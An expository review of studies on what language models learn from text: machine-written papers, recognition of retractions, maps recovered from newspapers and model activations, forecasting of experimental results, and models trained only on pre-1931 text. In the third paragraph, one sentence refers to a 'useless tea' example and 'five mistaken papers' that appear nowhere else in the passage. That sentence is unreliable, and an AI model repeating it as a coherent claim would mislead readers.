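Language models now write some of the text from which later models learn. This share is hard to measure, but one approach is to count words that chatbots favour. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) looks for 12 such terms in the titles and abstracts of papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. In 2024, at least one of them appeared in 8.1 percent of about three million published papers and in 15.8 percent of 1,657 retracted ones.

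These figures don't measure how many papers a machine wrote, because people also use the same words, and a researcher may properly use a chatbot to translate an account of a real experiment. The difference between published and retracted papers is also only suggestive, since journals retract papers for many reasons. Academic abstracts are also a poor guide to the rest of the web, where anyone can publish without an editor.

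Machine-written text can increase the number of times a claim appears without anyone checking it again. Suppose 100 web pages answer a question, 80 of them correctly, and a chatbot writes 100 more that repeat the answers in the same proportion. There are now 160 correct pages and 40 wrong ones, so each answer seems to have twice as much support. If the chatbot always repeats the majority answer instead, there are 180 correct pages and 20 wrong ones, and the text has become more accurate even though nobody has checked the answer again. Repeating the majority answer would make the text less accurate for the useless tea, where the majority is wrong, because the five mistaken papers could become the basis for hundreds of confident articles.

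People have always copied each other, so machine-written text differs mainly in cost and speed. People can also check it. If a programmer runs a chatbot's code, finds that it crashes and publishes a working version, the published code reflects a new check.

### Whether corrections reach the learner

One reply is that text also contains corrections. Researchers publish failed replications and critical reviews, and journals publish retraction notices. A model that learns from the whole record should learn from these too.

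The reply doesn't help with results that were never published, except through indirect clues such as the spread of p-values. It works better for published errors, and retractions are a good test because a journal has formally withdrawn the paper and usually said why. But a retracted paper's findings aren't always false. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) notes that a journal may withdraw a paper for plagiarism or duplicate publication, which leaves the result as well supported as before. It also cites earlier research showing that other scientists cite a paper less after its retraction but don't stop, and that most of the later citations are positive. A text learner therefore encounters the retraction notice alongside newer papers that treat the withdrawn work as sound.

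Thelwall and colleagues took 217 papers that had drawn a lot of attention online, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it to assess the paper's quality, 30 times per paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true, excluding papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of the notices about these papers may have come out after the model's training data ended, and the first test never asked about retractions, so the model might have identified some if asked.

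Thelwall (2026) dealt with both problems in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* He asked three models directly whether each of 161 of these papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the models ran offline, so they could not look anything up. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18 percent), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16 percent), and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12 percent). Even when the models recognised a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, while the official notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

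These numbers are low for such well-known papers, but the notices clearly had some effect. When Thelwall asked about 34,070 papers, almost none of them retracted, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in only about 0.1 percent of their usable answers. They also tended to recognise the same retractions. All three were right about 14 papers, when fewer than one would be expected if they had guessed independently at the same rates. The text about those 14 probably made their retractions easier to learn, possibly because they were widely discussed.

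The test may also understate what the models had learned. They often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they were searching the supplied text rather than drawing on their training. A different prompt might have elicited more. They were no better at spotting flawed research by reading it, though. When Thelwall asked whether full papers contained clear errors, Gemma answered yes for at least 97 percent of the papers in every journal he tried.

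Tools that can look things up do better, though not reliably. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 papers. Three tools built for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When the researchers asked only for an overview of a topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. The scoring was strict, so an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong.

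For *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues wrote questions designed to lead to 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of those answers (the study's table and text differ). DeepSeek's model used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count isn't evidence that it checks for retractions.

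All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise more retractions. Web search could also improve the results, but a system that finds a retraction notice by searching is checking the paper's current status, not relying on pretraining to have preserved the correction.

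## Facts about the world recovered from text alone

Somebody wrote down every claim discussed so far, but text can also carry facts that nobody wrote down, such as the rough position of one city relative to another, if enough sentences bear on them. Several research teams have extracted such facts, and their results are the most direct evidence for premise 3, that a text learner can recover the effects of checks on writing. The main difficulty in interpreting these studies is ruling out that the system just stored a sentence containing the answer.

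### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether writers discuss neighbouring cities in similar contexts. They took three to five million words each from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times of the mid-1990s, and picked 50 large American cities. Their method, *latent semantic analysis*, starts with a table with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph, and compresses each row to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if the paragraphs around them use similar words, even if no paragraph names both. Another program then arranged the cities on a flat surface so that cities with similar numbers lay close together.

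Neither program had any information about location, yet the arrangement resembled a map of the United States. Correlation measures how well two sets of numbers match, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. The arrangement's correlation with true longitude was between 0.29 and 0.61, and with true latitude between 0.32 and 0.44, depending on the newspaper. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their averaged positions were more accurate, with correlations of 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude.

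Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have looked alike in newspaper text only because "Tennessee" follows both. To test this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted only how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so the pattern didn't depend on the newspaper format, though it does seem to depend on which places writers mention together. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2021), Avery, Goldstone and Jones controlled co-occurrence experimentally and found conditions in which standard models of this kind could not reproduce a map.

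Louwerse and Zwaan also found that how often a newspaper named a city tracked its population fairly closely, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.85. But Boston appeared 1,679 times in their New York Times sample and El Paso 14 times, although Boston had only about 11 percent more people. This is reporting bias again, and it seems to affect people too. The students estimated the population of Las Vegas at 1.5 million on average, when the census figure was 258,295.

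### What three distances determine

Suppose the only facts in a collection of texts are that town A is 3 units from town B, B is 4 units from C, and A is 5 units from C. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a learner could work out that the straight roads from B to A and from B to C meet at a right angle, and that a well halfway along the straight line from A to C would be 2.5 units from all three towns. The texts don't mention an angle or a well, but anyone with a tape measure could check both conclusions.

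The distances don't determine where the towns are. If the area is small enough to treat as flat, B could be at (0, 0), A at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4). Placing B at (100, 50), A at (100, 53) and C at (96, 50) gives the same three distances, as does moving C in the original layout to (0, −4), which produces a mirror image. Three towns have six coordinates and the text gives three distances, so three numbers remain free, two for the triangle's position and one for its rotation. If nobody says whether a unit is a mile or a day's walk, the triangle's size is also unknown.

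A few more sentences would settle all this by tying the triangle to something outside it. "B is Lyon" fixes the position for a learner that already knows where Lyon is, "A is due east of B" fixes the rotation, and "C is north of B" rules out the mirror image.

With more towns, the distances between them become highly redundant. Fifty towns have 1,225 distances between them, but 97 numbers are enough to fix their layout apart from its position, rotation and reflection. If a typist gets one distance wrong, it will be inconsistent with the others, and a learner could notice. If every writer copied from a map that made all distances a tenth too long, the distances would still be consistent with each other, and the learner would recover a map that was a tenth too large.

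Louwerse and Zwaan's method had the same gap as the triangle, and they acknowledged that it could not distinguish the true map from one with north and south reversed. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, filled it with the words for directions. They took word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns by predicting which words occur near each other, for 25 European capitals in eight languages. For each city $k$ they computed

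$$\text{linguistic latitude}(k) = \cos(k, \text{North}) - \cos(k, \text{South})$$

where the cosine is a measure of how similar two vectors are. A city whose name is used more like "North" than like "South" gets a higher value. They did the same with "East" and "West". True latitude accounted for 24 percent of the variation in these values and true longitude for 10 percent, so the text did contain the directions, though faintly.

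Recovering a map from text doesn't show that the place exists. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012), a follow-up by Louwerse and Nick Benesh, reports that The Lord of the Rings encodes the spatial structure of Middle Earth. Tolkien kept his story consistent with a map he had drawn, which left the same kind of pattern in his prose as American geography left in the newspapers. These methods support premise 3, but premise 4, that the learner gives more weight to what people checked, needs other evidence.

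### Coordinates inside a language model

Large language models learn from far more text than newspaper samples provide. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes its input. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict a place's latitude and longitude. They tested the probe on places that they had not used to fit it. (Others have used similar probes to look for internal signs of whether a statement is true.)

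The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. R² is the share of the variation the probe explains. The error columns give roughly the fraction of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the probe predicted | R² | Error, normal test | Error with a whole block left out |
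|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (a country) |
| Location of places in the US | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (a state) |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (a borough) |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (a century) |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (a decade) |
| Date of a news headline | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (a year) |

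The last column controls for the possibility that the model has no map and stores only facts such as Lyon being in France. A probe fitted to the coordinates of other French places could then put every French place in the middle of France and still get a high R². So Gurnee and Tegmark left entire countries out when fitting the probe. Its errors on those countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. It tended to put them in the right position relative to other countries but at the wrong absolute location, much as the triangle has the right relations but no coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. They add that the model might instead store a hierarchy of memberships in regions that don't follow national borders.

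A probe can find information that the model never uses. In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by taking a single unit that tracked release dates in the smallest Llama 2 model and forcing it to different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book appeared. The predicted decade changed in all three cases.

The experiment gives less evidence about where the map came from. Many web pages print the coordinates of towns, and encyclopedias give people's dates of death, so the model may have read some of these answers directly. Still, memorizing a list of coordinates wouldn't obviously produce one linear formula that works for cities, lakes and buildings alike. But the study can't separate facts the model inferred from facts it read, because that would require control over what the model had seen.

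### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) had that control in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) random labels such as "City 50337", which no earlier text could have explained. They then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 25,225 examples that contained only distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and others.

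In one example, City 50337 was about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a circle. In another, it was 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, which leaves at most two places where the circles cross. A third distance normally decides between them. Each example gave only one relation, so the model had to combine several to identify the city. To make memorised facts less useful, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, and rounded the results.

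Then they asked the model which city the label stood for, without showing it any of the examples. Averaged over ten training runs, it gave the right name 56 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice among the five. When they asked which food people commonly eat in the city and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong answers, the model gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent. The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the question instead of training the model on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. GPT-3.5 then did no better than a baseline, which makes it unlikely that the trained models were recalling examples and working out the answer on the spot.

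The text learner has therefore combined many reports into a conclusion that none of them contained, and the conclusion matches an atlas. Two things made the task easier, however. The instructions with every example said that each label stood for a real city, and the model already knew where Sydney and Santiago are, an outside tie of the kind the triangle lacked. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when they included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They attribute this to a strong preference for well-known cities left over from pretraining, so what people write about most can outweigh correct measurements. For this reason, they used famous cities in the main experiment.

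Their other tests show similar strengths and weaknesses. Some models were trained on single flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, and others on flips of an 80 percent coin. Telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked directly, all the models preferred the answer 80 percent, but those trained on the 80 percent coin preferred it more strongly, which let the researchers classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models had learned the statistics better than they could report them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted. Both models are now old, and the researchers left open how well models make such inferences in ordinary pretraining. They thought it could be harder there because the text includes many irrelevant documents, but that its greater variety could also help.

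### Materials that nobody had linked to a use

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues looked for facts that people had not yet established. They trained word vectors on about 3.3 million abstracts of scientific papers published between 1922 and 2018. They used Word2vec, a program that treats a chemical formula as a word and learns to predict the words around it.

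The researchers were looking for thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. To get predictions rather than known results, they excluded every material that any abstract had mentioned together with "thermoelectric" or a related term. They ranked the other 7,663 by how closely their vectors matched the vector for "thermoelectric". One highly ranked compound, made of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium, often appeared near words such as "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds that contain sulphur, selenium or tellurium) and "band gap", as did many known thermoelectric materials. These shared words, which chemists had used for their own reasons, linked the compound to "thermoelectric".

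Physics calculations not used in the training supported the ranking. The *power factor* is one of the quantities that make a thermoelectric material useful. The ten highest-ranked candidates with available data had an average calculated power factor 3.6 times that of all candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectric materials.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also tested the method on past research, using 18 collections of abstracts that each ended before a different year from 2001 to 2018. They took the top 50 predictions from each collection. On average, a predicted material was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen candidate to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. It was three times as likely when compared only with materials that have a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. The top five predictions from the abstracts before 2009 included a compound of copper, gallium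 and tellurium, which a 2012 paper reported and which became one of the best thermoelectrics known.

The factor of eight measures which compounds researchers chose to study, not which ones work. A program could score well just by predicting which compounds would become fashionable in materials science. The calculated power factors don't have this weakness, so they are better evidence that the vectors captured something about the materials. With either kind of evidence, someone still had to make a compound and measure it to find out whether it worked.

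### When the record contains everything

The clearest case of a model recovering an unstated fact comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and any line of enemy discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's own changes colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre. If Black opens on d3, the white disc on d4 turns black, leaving four black discs and one white. The written record of this move is only "d3", but anyone who knows the rules can use the record to work out what is on all 64 squares after each move.

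Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, usually called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The network never received a picture of a board or a statement of the rules. Gurnee and Tegmark recount that Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that this representation was linear, so a simple probe like the one for latitude can read it.

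Othello is the limiting case because the list of moves fully determines the position. The list includes every move, dull or brilliant, so it has no reporting bias, and the rules never change. Writers of ordinary text leave out what is dull, the world changes while they write, and the same words can fit different states of affairs, as with the sentence about wading across the ford. Othello-GPT therefore shows that predicting text can produce a model of what lies behind the text, but it can't show how much of the world can be recovered from ordinary writing.

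### Smell, touch and movement

Text may also be a poor source for some facts, however much of it there is. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people on about 4,442 concepts, using existing human ratings. Raters had scored words for emotion, for each of the senses, and for how much a person uses various parts of the body with the thing named.

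The researchers compared patterns of similarity between concepts as well as individual scores. Pasta and roses might get similar ratings for smell, for example, but pasta is much closer to noodles in appearance and taste. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the team work, the models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least well on movement. Models trained on images as well as text (GPT-4 and Gemini) resembled people more than models trained on text alone (GPT-3.5 and PaLM).

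This fits Paik and colleagues' study of bananas and carrots, in which writers rarely stated an object's usual colour. People also have little reason to describe how they grip a cup, since they can show it. The advantage of the image-trained models is harder to interpret, because they were also newer and differed in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from pictures. The models were also compared with human ratings, and a model could get lead's melting point of 327 degrees right but still rate the feel of metal very differently from how people do.

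### What true assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what a learner could learn from unlimited text, which is a question for proof instead of experiment. They were responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. One objection to that argument was that programmers write tests into their code, such as the line "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write tests that pass, such lines reveal what expressions mean.

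Merrill and colleagues idealised this help by letting the learner ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always answering correctly. They defined success as *emulation*, which means giving expressions internal representations that are enough to tell whether any two are equal in any context.

They first proved that this is possible if every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that equals the expression it is trying to understand, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's meaning. "2+6" and "5+3" both lead to the same earliest string with the value 8, so they get the same number.

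Then they allowed values to depend on context and found a simple family of languages for which no such procedure exists. Each language has its own number M, unknown to the learner and possibly infinite, and a function that returns True if a number n, written in the program, is less than M. Suppose the learner checks whether the function equals True for various values of n up to 1,000, and it always does. M could be infinite, in which case the function always equals True, or it could be 1,001, in which case the function stops equaling True at 1,001. For any finite set of checks, some finite M gives the same results as an infinite one.

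This standard is strict, since a single mistake anywhere counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a known upper limit, the learner can find what it needs quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The impossibility is much like a limit on science, where a physicist who has tested a law up to some temperature cannot rule out that it breaks down just above that temperature. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect the greater complexity of English to make the task harder.

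Two details of the proof matter for inherited checks. First, the learner must finish its queries before anyone compares its representations, so it cannot look up the answer for a new n. A system that could run the program at that point would see whether it printed True, which is a live check. Second, the answers in the proof are always true, so nobody ever asserts that 2+6 is 9. Real code contains tests that fail, and real prose contains false statements. The positive result for arithmetic therefore assumes what premise 4 has to establish.

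## Predicting results that the training text did not contain

Sutton held that a language model can predict what a person would say about an event, but not the event itself. Researchers have tested this with results that nobody had published when a model's training data ended, which the model can't have copied. Several teams have asked models to forecast such results. Others have trained models only on text from before 1931, or before an even earlier date, and then measured how they handle what came later.

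### Picking the real abstract

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts that the Journal of Neuroscience published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that changed the result but still made sense. If the real abstract reports that a drug impaired memory in mice, for example, the altered one might report that it improved memory. The test-taker picks the real abstract, so guessing scores 50 percent.

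The researchers used each model to score how surprising each version was, rather than asking it a question, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4 percent. The human average rose to 66.2 percent among experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item. Models with only 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones.

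The models might have already read the abstracts. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared how well an ordinary compression program could shrink each passage with how well the model predicted it. If a passage is hard to compress but the model predicts it well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, while the BrainBench abstracts did not. But for models whose training data the researchers knew, the measure gave much the same values for papers inside and outside the data, so it may not detect a paper that a model has read once.

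Two other checks are better. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online as preprints before training ended. A model that researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not overlap with the test also beat the experts.

Results could also leak through the opening of an abstract, because scientists write it after they know the result and tend to choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that opens with evidence that a brain chemical supports memory fits poorly with a finding that blocking the chemical had no effect on memory. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that differed, accuracy fell sharply. They take this as evidence that the models combine information from the whole abstract, including the method. That is probably right, but the background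 may also have helped by hinting at the result, and a scientist forecasting a planned experiment has no such hints.

The models also seem to use different clues from the experts. Items that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others (a correlation of 0.75), but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also do very well on BrainBench. The models' correct predictions are still correct, but these findings suggest that BrainBench measures a feel for which results go with which methods in published papers, rather than an understanding of brains.

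### Forecasting surveys

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance. Giving the model the experiment's materials instead of a summary written afterwards avoids the problem with abstracts.

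The team prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, and compared the simulated answers between groups. If the simulated people who read a message about flooding rate a climate policy at 54 out of 100 on average, and those who read nothing rate it at 50, the predicted effect of the message is 4 points.

An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used slightly different data (476 effects and 105,165 participants). Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, accounting for about 72 percent of the variation, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The 2026 paper describes the accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training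 data ended, and for models whose weights are public.

The predictions were too large, however, which correlation doesn't measure. If four messages shift opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the true value. Someone could use these predictions to pick the best message but would be misled about whether it is worth the money.

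Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 *megastudies*, which each compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. Correlations were lower here, though comparable to those of pooled experts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report similar results for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecasts correlated with real effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. So even when the record contains enough for a good forecast, a given model may not be able to use it.

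These studies show that Sutton's claim is too strong, but they rely on surveys, which suit a model trained on text. A survey records what people say, so predicting its outcome is the same task as predicting what a person would say. Field experiments are a harder test because they record what people do in ordinary life. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models reached about 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. It also cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another (for instance, a discount that persuades only existing customers). Interactions are harder to guess from a general sense of how people behave.

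### Experiments that find nothing

If researchers mostly publish experiments that worked, a model that learns from their papers should overestimate how often experiments work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) makes this prediction and proposes testing it on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but reports no results. A model would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what the investigators knew at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. The paper predicts that the model will be too optimistic about the trials that failed.

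*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests AI systems that analyse biomedical data. To find studies whose results a model could not recall, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a neutral question from each paper, without the data, and had it guess the finding. It predicted a statistically significant effect for 80 percent of all the papers, and for 61 percent (63 out of 104) of the papers that had found no effect.

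The guesses contain some information, since a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of paper apart would have predicted an effect for about 80 percent of the null papers as well. But the model still got most of the null results wrong. Publication bias is one possible reason. Another is that people tend to test treatments they already have grounds to think work. Predicting an effect would also be the right bet for someone guessing what a published paper says. Under Sutton's distinction, a model can be well tuned to the published literature without being well tuned to what happens in the laboratory.

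The researchers then let the models check their guesses by analysing each study's data. This corrected between 69 and 84 percent of the errors the models had made from text alone, and seldom overturned a correct guess.

To forecast replications, a model must predict which published results will appear again when someone repeats the experiment, which is close to predicting which claims survive a check. Human forecasters are quite good at this but too optimistic. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) examines 70 replicated studies for which researchers had run *prediction markets*, where people trade on whether a replication will succeed. The market prices predicted the outcomes well but were higher than the actual success rate. The evidence that prices were too high is modest (a p-value of 0.084). A statistical estimate of each finding's chance of replicating, which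 costs far less than a market, showed no clear bias.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites work in which the pooled forecasts of several language models matched or came close to those of human crowds. Ashokkumar and colleagues tried using models to identify effects that need replication. A model that matches a crowd can still be wrong, since the crowd leans towards optimism. Many well-known replications were also published years ago, so a model's training text may have included their results.

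The same question arises for forecasts of news events. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July post by the Forecasting Research Institute titled "AI Models Have Likely Reached Parity with Superforecasters on ForecastBench". Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But if a model can read the week's news before it answers, its forecast rests partly on fresh reports and is weaker evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

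### Measuring surprise in models of old text

The surest way to keep later results out of a model is to train it on text that predates them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library.

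Both teams measured how surprising later events were to their models, in *bits per byte*. To get this figure, the researchers add up the same penalties that pretraining uses for every token in a description, divide by ln 2 to convert the sum into bits, and divide by the length of the text in bytes (in plain English, one byte is one character):

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln p}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

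Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the entire description. In the earlier example, a model gave "327" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of 3.9. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 5.6 bits, and dividing that by the three bytes of "327" gives about 1.9 bits per byte.

Small differences in bits per byte mean large differences in probability, because each extra bit halves the probability. A 60-character sentence has a probability of one in 2⁶⁰ at 1.0 bit per byte and one in 2⁸⁴ at 1.4. The second probability is 2²⁴ times lower, or about 17 million times.

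Levine and colleagues measured a model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Average surprise rose after the model's 1930 cutoff, most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. For each model trained on old text, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that had presumably been trained on text about all the events, it stayed flat or fell slightly. The rise began shortly before the cutoff, perhaps because people keep writing about an event for decades, so a corpus that ends in 1913 contains little about 1910.

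This shows that the cutoffs work, but it is a poor measure of foresight. A description of the first moon landing would surprise a 1930 model because of the words "Apollo 11", even if the model gave a fairly high probability to people reaching the moon. A fairer test would, like BrainBench, compare a true description with an altered one in the same vocabulary. Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt, and plan others to show how forecasts improve with model size and worsen for events further in the future.

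### How later text gets in

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also asked each model what it knew about 1,744 of the events, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite marked the answers. The strict mark required the correct year and some correct information beyond the question, and the relaxed mark required only the additional information. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later text leaked into the training data.

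| Model (conversational version) | Weights | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict / relaxed | Later events, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The leaks are small, but the low scores on earlier events mean that these models often fail to reproduce facts that were almost certainly in their training text. That text may therefore also contain later material that the questions didn't bring out. The team traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a Victorian one.

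Talkie has a more obvious leak of later text. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his legislation. (The text of the post attributes this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but the caption attributes it to the released version.) A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt had just won re-election as governor of New York, but could not have guessed that a "National Recovery Act" would follow in 1933. Talkie also gave 1935 as the date of two other laws passed in 1933, which fits a model that had picked up fragments of later text and not a full account.

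Levine and colleagues found that the released model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Yet Talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to a 2026 article on the model in The Decoder, a technology news site. A few leaked documents evidently aren't enough to change the model's forecasts, but they make an isolated success suspect, because a striking forecast may repeat something from a leaked document.

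Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues drew their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They concede that this made some of its behaviour anachronistic. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues were stricter, and accepted a training response only if all its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", came from the old passage it was based on.

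### Errors of the period

Text from 1930 contains a good deal of science that still holds. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues gave the old-text models a multiple-choice test of school science written for modern pupils, and writers before 1931 had already checked many of the answers. On the easier part, where most questions have four options and guessing would score about 25 percent, Talkie scored 55.8 percent and TypewriterLM 43.3 percent. GPT-2 XL, a small modern model from 2019, scored 50.8 percent.

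They also got things wrong, and a text learner should inherit their errors. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the figure until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. Painter's figure came from a real check with a microscope, and other biologists thought they had confirmed it. A model that had learned the biology of 1930 well ought to answer 48, and nothing in its training text would give it reason to doubt that.

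This is still an expectation, because the evaluations of Talkie and TypewriterLM cover events and general ability but don't score the models on discarded science. In the nearest experiment, from *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a tiny model of 110 million weights on about 30 million tokens, then trained a copy of it further on astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. The extra training should have made Earth-centred statements more common, but they fell from 3.3 percent of outputs to 1.9 percent. Statements that the Earth moves also became rarer. The researchers think the model was too small to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. If so, the result is weak evidence about inherited belief.

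A better test would need questions whose accepted answer has changed since the cutoff and questions whose answer has not. It would also have to look at which wrong answers the model gives. Talkie fails to recall about half of the older events even under the relaxed scoring, so an answer of 30 chromosomes would show only ignorance, while 48 would show that the model had learned the period's mistake.

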